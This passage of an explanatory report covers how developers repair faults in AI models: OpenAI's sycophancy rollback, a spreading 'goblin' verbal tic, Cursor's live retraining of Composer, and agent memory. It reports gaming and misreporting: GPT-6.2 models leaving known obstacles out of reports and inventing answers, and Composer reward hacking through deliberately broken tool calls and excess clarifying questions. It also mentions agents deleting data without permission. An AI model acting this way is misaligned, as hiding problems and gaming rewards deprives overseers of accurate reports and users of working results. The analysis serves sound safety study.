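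The protests show that flattery is hard to repair permanently because some customers experience the repair as a loss. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had also been attractive partly because users returned to it frequently. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November, was more conversational and was the version that did slightly worse on emotional reliance. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH remained, though the timing doesn't prove that it caused the decline.

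### How good the review was

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin". Two days later, he welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good outage post-mortem, the account engineers write after a service fails. The comparison is fair because OpenAI explained how it trains and tests its models, identified a likely cause in its own reward signals, and admitted that it had overruled its testers. It could have blamed the system prompt, which was easy to change, and left the training process alone.

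The *Tech Brief*, written by four former US government technologists in July 2025, is more critical. It objects that OpenAI published only general descriptions of its repairs and did not arrange for independent verification. It also asks who approved the update, what score it would have needed to pass, and how OpenAI told users that some replies they received might have been harmful. GPT-5's flattery scores, published a week later, partly answered the first objection. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, thought a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

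By the standards of a hospital review, OpenAI diagnosed the problem well and made strong repairs. It retrained the model and added tests, whereas many hospitals would have written a reminder. It did less well on accountability, because it didn't name who was responsible for each promise and it measured most of the results itself. OpenAI chose the test conversations, used AI models to grade many of the replies, and decided which scores to publish.

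Outsiders have checked some of OpenAI's work on distress. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

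The developer Tim Duffy published a test for flattery called syco-bench soon after the rollback, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Anybody can use such a test to compare models on invented conversations, but only OpenAI can measure how often ChatGPT flatters people in real ones. The figures it published for GPT-5 came from its own early A/B tests.

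## The spread of goblins in GPT-5 models

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. One "little goblin" could be charming, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), but the creatures became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI traced the cause of this harmless habit more precisely than that of ChatGPT's flattery, but the next model still had the habit.

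### The first check and the second

Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to check for them too. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, since no test score had collapsed and a rare word can still be rare after becoming almost three times as common.

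After OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. A second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were especially common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

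Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 26.7 times its proportional share. The other 97.5% of responses produced 33.3% of the mentions, or about 0.34 times their share. Nerdy therefore used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

An overall average can hide a difference that large. If goblins appear in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary responses and 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy responses, the average across ChatGPT is only about 3 in 10,000, even though a Nerdy user sees a goblin mentioned about once every 130 responses. If OpenAI had broken down the figures by personality in November, it might have found the source months earlier, though the pattern may have been weaker then.

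### How OpenAI found the reward

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because answers about fantasy novels will mention goblins more often than answers about tax, and may score differently for unrelated reasons.

One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the attempts with creatures in them, whereas a reward with no preference would do so in about half. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21). If the datasets were independent, a reward with no preference would therefore reach 76.2% by chance at most about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI had selected the most suspicious of several rewards, which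 makes a coincidence more likely, but the usage figures had already pointed to the same personality.

It is less clear why the reward gave those attempts higher scores. It may have favoured the word "goblin" itself, or the playfulness it was supposed to encourage, since a reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the otherwise unchanged reply again, but it doesn't describe such a test. Training would make goblins more common in either case, but the difference matters for the repair, because a reward that favours playfulness in general could encourage a different tic next time.

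The reward also couldn't directly explain the third of mentions that occurred without the Nerdy prompt, because OpenAI had applied it only when that prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The rate was much lower without the prompt, but both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. This is plausible because the same weights produce responses with and without the Nerdy personality. But something else in the training could have made the habit more common in both. Training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have tested the conclusion more directly, but it would have been expensive.

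### How rewarded replies became training data

The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI reuses some of the replies that its models write during reinforcement learning as training examples. A playful reply that mentioned a goblin and scored well could become one of these examples. A model trained on it would mention goblins more often, and some of those replies could become examples as well.

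At this stage the model doesn't need a reward to mention goblins, because it is imitating its training examples. Removing the faulty reward therefore isn't enough if the old replies stay in the training data. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter that deleted every example that mentioned an animal would also have deleted useful answers about animals.

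OpenAI addressed the causes by retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removing the reward that favoured creatures, and filtering training data that contained creature words. Mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's reasoning version as soon as Nerdy was gone. That drop didn't depend on any change to the model's weights, because OpenAI had stopped using the prompt that led to most of them.

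GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never had the Nerdy personality as an option, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI's employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's system prompt.

| Repair | Effect on GPT-5.4 | Effect on GPT-5.5 | Expected effect on later models |
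|---|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | Fewer mentions | Did not prevent the habit | Removes the setting in which it was most common |
| Remove the reward | None, as training was over | Too late | Stops new training from encouraging the habit |
| Filter the training data | None, as training was over | Too late | Gives the model fewer examples to imitate |
| Add an instruction to Codex | Not aimed at this model | Discourages mentions in Codex only | None, unless OpenAI keeps the instruction |

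### Why the next model often misses the repair

Developers usually start training their next model before they know everything wrong with the current one. The number of models that inherit a fault depends on how long training takes, how often the developer releases models, and how long it takes to find the fault's cause.

Suppose a company releases a model every month and a half, and each takes four months from the start of training to release. One model has a fault, and the company finds the cause four months after launch. By then it has released two more models and is training another three, so five later models may carry the fault. Had it found the cause on launch day, two later models would already have been in training. A serious fault could reach as many later models as a harmless one unless the company stopped a training run or delayed a release.

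A developer can sometimes add a repair after training begins, although this example assumes it can't. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, released its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026. Three days later, according to Wu and colleagues, it replaced the model with a less repetitive version under the same name. This was much faster than waiting for the next model, but customers who had tested the original were now using a version they hadn't tested.

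OpenAI could presumably have given GPT-5.5 extra training against goblins too, but it would then have had to check that this hadn't made the model worse at something important. That is a lot of work to get rid of a harmless word, so an instruction was a reasonable choice.

A developer can detect an inherited fault without knowing its cause if it keeps a list of known faults and tests every new model for them. Counting mentions of goblins takes little effort, and OpenAI had been able to do it since November. OpenAI reports that the investigation also produced new tools for auditing how its models behave, which could shorten the next search for a cause.

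### What the Codex instruction could do

The instruction barred GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports. It appeared twice in the system prompt that OpenAI published on GitHub, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

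OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions, for users who wanted the creatures back. The command works because the instructions don't change the model's weights. They also don't apply to GPT-5.5 outside Codex.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the instruction worked. One small experiment, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, asked five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. With Codex's system prompt, none of them mentioned goblins in ten attempts. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 didn't mention goblins without the prompt either, so the question didn't trigger their habit. Finding no mentions in ten attempts is also compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

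### Tics in later models

The best test of OpenAI's other repairs is whether goblins became rarer in models that started training after it found the cause. There seem to be no published goblin rates for any model after GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues, who searched for evidence up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models from any developer. As with hospital reports, a lack of new complaints would be weak evidence that the repairs worked.

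There are some signs of other tics. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), reports that the developer Theo Browne and a friend each asked GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, to design an original level for a different game. Both got a watery level with bells, called "Bellwether". Two examples could be a coincidence, and nothing connects them to the Nerdy reward. But removing one reward and filtering a list of creatures wouldn't prevent a habit that had a different origin.

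Browne also disliked the model's impenetrable jargon. He pleaded with it in the system prompt to explain things in the simplest possible words, but this made no difference. Clear writing is harder to enforce through a system prompt than a ban on a particular word, because it depends on the model's judgement of what is clear, and that judgement may be at fault.

### Unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2

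OpenAI used instructions again in November 2026, against a more serious fault. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, the two new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, if a file is missing, an agent might finish what it can and not mention the missing file.

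According to the system card figures given by 极客公园, Astra hid problems caused by an obstacle such as a missing file in 22.28% of cases, up from 11.09%, and Sol did so in 24.08%. The rate of invented answers in a test with a broken search tool also rose, from 7.58% to 23.00%, when the model was called through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

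Unlike with the goblins, OpenAI had a way to measure this fault before it released GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from 7 October, already lists tests called "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models with worse results and an added instruction. Less than two months earlier, it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because that model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. GPT-6.2's omissions may have been milder, but outsiders can't tell how serious an omission OpenAI would accept.

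An omitted obstacle is also much harder for users to notice than a goblin. Anyone who sees "goblin" in a database report knows at once that the instruction has failed, but a user who is told that a task is complete may not find out about the missing file for weeks, if ever, so nobody can tell from complaints how often the instruction fails. The test results may not match ordinary use either, because according to 极客公园, in 85% of test runs the model's written reasoning included a suspicion that it was being tested.

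### When an instruction is enough

Instructions have advantages as a first response. A developer can write one in an afternoon, see whether it helps, and delete it if it causes trouble. The weights stay the same, so earlier tests of the model remain useful. An instruction can also contribute to a permanent repair if the developer collects replies the model wrote while following it, then trains the model to give similar replies without it.

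An instruction may be enough for a harmless fault, particularly one that is a nuisance in only one product. For the goblins, OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data, so the instruction was needed only until a model trained with these changes was ready. If the changes worked, OpenAI could drop the instruction for later models.

An instruction is too weak to be the only repair for a fault such as hidden obstacles. Hospital safety experts would class it with reminders. An instruction protects only people who use the product that contains it, so a company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 has to know about the fault and write its own. The next model may follow the same wording less reliably.

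OpenAI may be working on a deeper fix for the omissions, but its public promises are vague. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that coming releases would prioritise making the models "nice to work with". That could mean more honest reports, or only clearer and friendlier ones.

To check whether the instruction is still needed, OpenAI could run both tests on each new model without it. SecureBio did something similar when it tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate filters switched off and found that the model had lost a safeguard. If the new model reliably reports obstacles without being told to, the instruction is no longer needed as a stopgap. If the omissions return, the fault is still in the weights, even if the results in Codex look good.

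## Cursor's retraining on live use every few hours

A repair to a model's weights usually reaches users only with the next model. In 2026 Cursor, the coding tool company, cut that wait to about five hours for its own model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how the company did it. RL stands for reinforcement learning, and each cycle has five steps:

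1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of words and code that a model reads and writes, from people using the current version.
2. Its software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor uses those rewards to update all of Composer's weights.
4. It tests the new version for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions. These can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer. OpenAI's simulated user, who kept making conflicting edits, could prepare a model only for the situation OpenAI had thought of, while real users also create situations that nobody planned.

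### Why the data has to be fresh

In a simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task several times and reward the better attempts. A real user usually sees one attempt, and may be pleased with it only because the task was easy. This is probably one reason Jackson and colleagues found users' reactions noisy and needed large batches of them.

Data is "on-policy" when it comes from the same version of the model that the developer is training. Training on older data can push a model too far. Suppose one version asks clarifying questions in 5% of sessions, only when a request is unclear, and users like the questions. Training on those sessions makes questions more common. If Cursor kept using the same data after the rate had reached 30%, training would still push the rate up, even if users of the current version were tired of the questions, because their irritation would appear only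 in newer data.

Cursor takes similar care in simulations. It can update the model's weights partway through a task, so that a newer version produces the later steps (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

The need for large, fresh batches of data favours companies with many users. A company with a hundredth of Cursor's traffic would take about three weeks to collect the same amount, and by then most of it would be out of date.

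### The tests before each release

Cursor's main test is CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The requests are short, with a median of 390 characters, but a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. The technical report also describes smaller tests, including one for how the model handles ambiguous requests and one for whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question.

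These tests can detect a version that has become worse at programming, but they are less suited to detecting a slow decline. A release every five hours makes 144 releases in a month. If each one lowered a score by 0.05 points, the total loss would be about 7 points, but every release would pass a test that can detect only a one-point change. Comparing each version with one from a month earlier would reveal the loss. Jackson and colleagues mention only the risk that a version is worse than the previous one.

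Each version may also be in use for only five hours. Even if Cursor collects the 30,000 conversations needed to rule out a fault as common as 1 in 10,000, users will have a different version by the time somebody has checked those conversations. Consecutive versions are probably similar, so the results would still be evidence about the new version, but not proof.

### What the A/B test measured

Cursor compared users' reactions to an updated Composer 1.5 in an A/B test.

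| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

These appear to be relative changes. If users had sent a dissatisfied message in 10% of sessions, they would now send one in about 9.7%. The improvement is modest, though it could add up if later updates brought similar gains. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error, so chance could explain some of the improvement.

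The test also didn't measure whether the code was correct or secure. An edit can stay in a program because it works or because nobody has noticed that it's faulty. A user who gives up and leaves doesn't send a dissatisfied message. The test measured much the same kind of approval that the training rewarded, as with the thumbs-up data in GPT-4o.

The gains may not have lasted either. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Those weights didn't include anything Composer 1.5 had learned from live use, so Cursor would have had to train Composer 2 to do the same things again. Corrections to the reward are easier to keep, because Cursor can use the same reward to train the next model.

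### How Composer avoided bad scores

Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. For instance, a model might split code into needlessly small functions because they score better on a measure of complexity. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score.

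In an example with invented numbers, a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer would succeed at a hard task 30% of the time. A genuine attempt then scores −0.4 on average. A broken call gets no score, because Cursor throws the example away. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely but never discourages broken calls, so broken calls can take their place.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call now scores −1, so an honest attempt always scores at least as well. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

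In the second, subtler hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Good programmers also ask questions when an edit is risky, but under Cursor's reward, asking too often was never a disadvantage. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was editing code less often, and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

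Cursor hasn't published that change, but it must have been harder to design than the first repair, because some questions are useful. With the same invented scores, a penalty of 1 for every question would make Composer attempt an edit with only a 10% chance of success, since the edit's average score of −0.8 is still better than −1. With a penalty of 0.2, Composer would ask only when its chance of success was below 40%. Someone has to decide how low that chance should be before Composer asks.

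Cursor's test of whether Composer leaves code alone would not have caught this hack, because a model that avoids editing would do well on it. A companion test needs to check that the model edits when it should.

### When a reward hack becomes a bug report

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users notice that their work isn't done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

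The clarifying questions partly support this. Users could see them, but the reward favoured them, so training alone would have made the problem worse. Cursor found it because its staff were also monitoring the editing rate, which the questions affected. A hack becomes a bug report only if a user complains about it or a developer is monitoring something that it changes.

The claim fails when users can't see the harm. Suppose Composer writes code that works in ordinary use but has a security hole. The user keeps the edit, and training makes similar code more likely. Feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour, but an attacker might not find the hole for three weeks. Cursor could release about 100 versions in that time. Flattery is even harder to catch through user feedback, because users may notice it and like it.

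Users may also be checking agents' work less. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as a growing bottleneck as agents work in parallel. A programmer who supervises five agents has less time to check each one's work, so the programmer's satisfaction is weaker evidence that the work was good.

### Why a rare disaster barely changes an average

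Even a disaster that the user notices immediately may have little effect on training. Suppose an agent can delete old files without asking permission. This saves time, so the average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.82 in sessions where the question comes up. But in one session in 10,000, the agent deletes something irreplaceable, and the furious user's reaction scores −1.

| Behaviour | Usual reward | Disasters per 10,000 sessions | Average reward |
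|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before deleting | 0.80 | 0 | 0.8000 |
| Delete without asking | 0.82 | 1 | 0.8198 |

The disaster lowers the average by less than 0.0002, about a hundredth of what the convenience adds, so training favours deleting without asking. This would reverse only if one destroyed project scored about −200, about 200 times as bad as an ordinary complaint.

Many batches also wouldn't contain a disaster. If the question comes up in 5,000 sessions per cycle, there is about a 61% chance that none ends in disaster, in which case the update will be based only on the convenience.

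A higher penalty helps only if the software detects a disaster from a written description, and it would make updates even noisier. A barrier such as Replit's separate databases is a better fix for this kind of failure because it doesn't depend on how often the failure appears in the training data. A developer could also add a release test for destructive actions and not let gains elsewhere offset a bad result.

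### When learning on the job makes a model worse

Cursor has published little about how its loop performs over months. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed much smaller models for up to a year. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp repeated this in 127 runs with different judges.

In most of the runs, the model shopped in a simulated online store and took an exam on 50 tasks it had never trained on. Exam scores could range from 0 to 100, and an untrained model scored about 13. The table shows the averages from the first experiment.

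| Who chose the training examples | Score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| A program that knew whether the purchase was right | 63 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, given the user's words | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly at first. They averaged 55 after a week, or 45 if they were also given the user's words, before declining. In a year-long version, the models that received input from users ended at 5, while the one trained on true outcomes ended at 61.

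Kongsilp then added a separate model to classify users' reactions. The second version of this model misclassified polite replies as approval. In one case the agent failed to buy a pair of loafers, the user thanked it warmly for trying, and the failed attempt became a training example. Three of the five shopping models that used this version were trained on such failures on the first night. They fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

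A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. When tested on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of the cases where users complained politely or gave up for successes, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. Four of its five shopping models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but only between 9 and 22 by day 60. Most of their training examples were still correct, but there were only about two a day. Kongsilp couldn't explain the decline.

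Reading users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know whether the AI succeeded. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see the database where the agent was supposed to change their bookings. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations accepted for training were failures. After training, the larger of the two models completed 4% of its exam tasks, down from 23%. Even with perfectly accurate judgements of success, it dropped to 13%, perhaps because most of its successes, and so most of its training, came from airline tasks.

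These experiments may exaggerate the danger for a model like Composer. The users were simulated, and the shopping models mostly learned to complete a purchase. They also trained on so few examples that one mistake could dominate a night's training, whereas Composer learns from billions of tokens at a time. But a large batch averages out only random errors. If users consistently approve of code whose faults they can't see, training on more data will make the model more likely to learn to write such code.

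### What users know that a model doesn't

User feedback can still supply information that a developer can't get elsewhere. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two models to improve faulty answers, with and without a user's feedback. In one experiment they planted the faults, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user, not just the inactive ones. In the other they used complaints from real conversations.

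| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted faults | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted faults | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The results for planted faults are more reliable than those for real conversations. An AI judge decided whether each answer had dealt with the complaint, and human checkers mostly agreed with it on planted faults, but their agreement on real conversations was only modestly better than chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of single answers, so their results show that feedback contains useful information, but not that a model would retain it after training.

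They also took the real conversations in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the fault, and asked a stronger AI model which answer was better. It chose the corrected answer in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. A developer who relied on such a judge for release tests might therefore reject an updated model that had learned what users were trying to teach it.

Cursor's loop also loses some of this information when it converts a reaction into a score. A deleted edit shows that the user didn't want it, but not why. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor later used written explanations to train Composer 2.5. When the model called the wrong tool, the team inserted text that suggested better ones, then used the corrected output to teach the model. These explanations came from Cursor's developers, who can describe only faults they already know about.

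### Storing failures and rejecting bad updates

A batch of recent data soon goes out of date, but a record of a rare failure may be useful for years. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested FailBank, a method that stores such records. The method trains models that control simulated robot arms, which have to pick up one object without disturbing others nearby.

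The usual protection is a shield, a program that corrects a robot's dangerous movements as they happen. Like an output filter, it leaves the model unchanged. In one task, the model kept moving the robot's arm toward an onion, and the shield kept pushing the arm away from the bottles around the onion until time ran out.

With FailBank, the shield only records what it would have done. The method stores the useful corrections together with examples of successful movements, so that the model doesn't get worse at what it already does well. Each round, it trains a fresh copy of the original model on everything stored.

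The new version must then pass a check on examples kept out of training. It can't fit them much worse than the original model does, and its first movements can't differ too much from the original's. If it fails, Cui and colleagues discard it but keep the stored records for another attempt. Because the comparison is always with the original, small changes can't build up unnoticed over many versions.

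| Model | Measure | Original | With the shield | With FailBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Tasks completed | 66.0% | 49.1% | 74.5% |
| π0.5 | Cost of unwanted contact | 47.76 | 29.01 | 30.76 |
| π0 | Tasks completed | 47.5% | 44.9% | 54.4% |
| π0 | Cost of unwanted contact | 10.62 | 6.27 | 8.09 |

The robots had collected data on only one of the ten tasks in these averages, so the lesson carried over to new situations, though not to all of them. FailBank improved both measures in eight of the 20 combinations of two models and ten tasks.

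Cursor couldn't simply copy this method. The simulated shield had access to the exact position of every object and could propose a better movement, but no program can work out what Composer should have done in every coding session. FailBank's check also measures only how much the model has changed, so it could accept a small but harmful update or reject a large but useful one.

Storing failures is also dangerous if they are mislabelled. After one of Kongsilp's models learned from a polite surrender on its first night, it kept replaying bad examples and scored 0 for the rest of the 60 days. Incidents with a verified outcome, such as a deleted database, are safer to store than users' reactions.

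Developers can get fresh training data from an old failure if they store the situation in which it happened, not just the model's response. For example, if Composer deleted a project, Cursor could rebuild that session and have every later version attempt the same task. Cursor could then train on the current model's own behaviour, even if no user had run into the problem for months.

### What happened after SpaceX bought Cursor

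SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor in April 2026 and completed the $60 billion purchase in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. By then Cursor was also training larger models with SpaceX's AI division. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, published in July, reports that the model was trained partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents.

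This is a slower way to learn from users, because their sessions help to train the next model instead of updating the current one. Cursor also accidentally included an old copy of its own code in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, a test based on work by Cursor's engineers. Cursor left the result out of its comparison and removed the code from the data for future models.

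For Grok 4.6, Cursor used AI models to filter problematic records out of the training data. Findings by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that such a filter could miss faults that only a user would recognise. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours. In November, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported a conventional sequence for the next version: initial training, reinforcement learning, then a limited release.

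*Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November but kept the software that runs its agents. None of these announcements mentions updates every five hours. Cursor had promised in July to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of its size, so the retraining loop may still be running for them. SpaceX doesn't seem to have announced whether the loop has ended or now includes Grok.

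Longer tasks would make such a loop harder to run. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work in the background for hours and users to give feedback less often, but on a complete result. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five, the version that started the task will be out of date when the user sees the result.

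## Memory that carries lessons between sessions

Only a company that controls a model's weights can retrain it as Cursor did, but others can write down a lesson for the model to use in later sessions. This is called external memory. A stored lesson helps only if it reaches the model's input and the model follows it.

### How a lesson reaches a later session

Suppose a coding agent runs a company's clean-up script and wipes live customer records, because the script uses the live database unless the command names another one. Preventing a repeat takes four steps:

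1. After the session, the agent writes a lesson: "When running the clean-up script, name the test database."
2. Software stores the lesson, usually with a note of when it applies.
3. When somebody asks for another clean-up, the agent or its software searches the store and adds the lesson to the model's input.
4. The model writes a command that names the test database.

If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the lesson prevents the failure only about 66% of the time.

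The first step can fail because a model usually decides what to keep. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems compress their memories, points out that any mistake in that decision becomes a permanent part of the memory. For example, the coding agent might blame the wrong command and store advice that doesn't help.

A stored lesson can also go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for a dinner recommendation in Singapore. With an older kind of memory, ChatGPT might still recommend restaurants in Singapore after the user has flown home.

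Many stores retrieve entries by similarity of meaning, which works badly when several entries are nearly the same. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) tested this on facts about drugs, such as how strongly one cancer drug blocks each of two related proteins. The top search result was the right fact only 20% of the time, whereas matching the exact names of the drug and the protein found the right fact every time. Zahn and Chana are proposing their own kind of store, and they designed the test to be difficult for similarity search. But a company with ten similar clean-up scripts could have the same problem.

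A lesson may have no effect even when it is in the model's input. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions, although the user had just repeated an instruction to wait for approval.

### Whom the lesson reaches

| Kind of memory | Who writes it | Whom a lesson reaches | Who can correct it |
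|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer assistant's memory | The assistant, from one person's chats | That person | That person |
| A project's instruction file | People on the project, or their agents | Everyone whose agent reads the file | Anyone who can edit the file |
| A store shared by many agents | Any agent with permission to write | Every agent that searches the store | Other agents, or whoever runs the store |

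An instruction file is a plain text file kept with a project. A coding agent reads the whole file at the start of each session, so it doesn't have to search for the right lesson. A shared store can hold far more, but the agent has to find the relevant entry.

None of these helps other people who use the same model elsewhere. If Replit's agent had stored a lesson after deleting Jason Lemkin's database, that lesson might have protected his next project, but other customers would still have needed Replit to separate development databases from production ones. A lesson can spread further if the developer trains a model on it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off.

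### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which it usually saved only when a user told it to remember something. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and updates ChatGPT's memory of the user. The version released in June 2026 relies mainly on this process, which is meant to change "you're going to Singapore in July" to "you went to Singapore" once the trip is over.

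Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results.

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements, but the newer version still failed more than a quarter of the tests on following preferences, so someone who has told ChatGPT never to suggest a certain command can't rely on it to comply.

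Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out. ChatGPT also doesn't search a user's history for every reply. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so a wrong lesson can outlast the chat.

Claude saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can edit a topic, and the change applies to every later conversation. Each project also has its own memory. Owners of company accounts can turn memory off for everyone, but they can't view or edit an individual member's memories. This protects employees' privacy, but it also prevents the company from adding a lesson to everyone's memory or removing a bad one.

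Privacy protections can prevent Claude from saving a lesson. By default, it doesn't store information about a user's health. If a user points out that a recipe Claude suggested contains something they're allergic to, they may have to mention the allergy again in the next session, unless they have chosen to let Claude remember sensitive topics.

Both companies present memory mainly as a way to personalise replies. Memory can also make some failures worse. For example, OpenAI had seen it increase flattery in some conversations.

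### A test on 97 banking tasks

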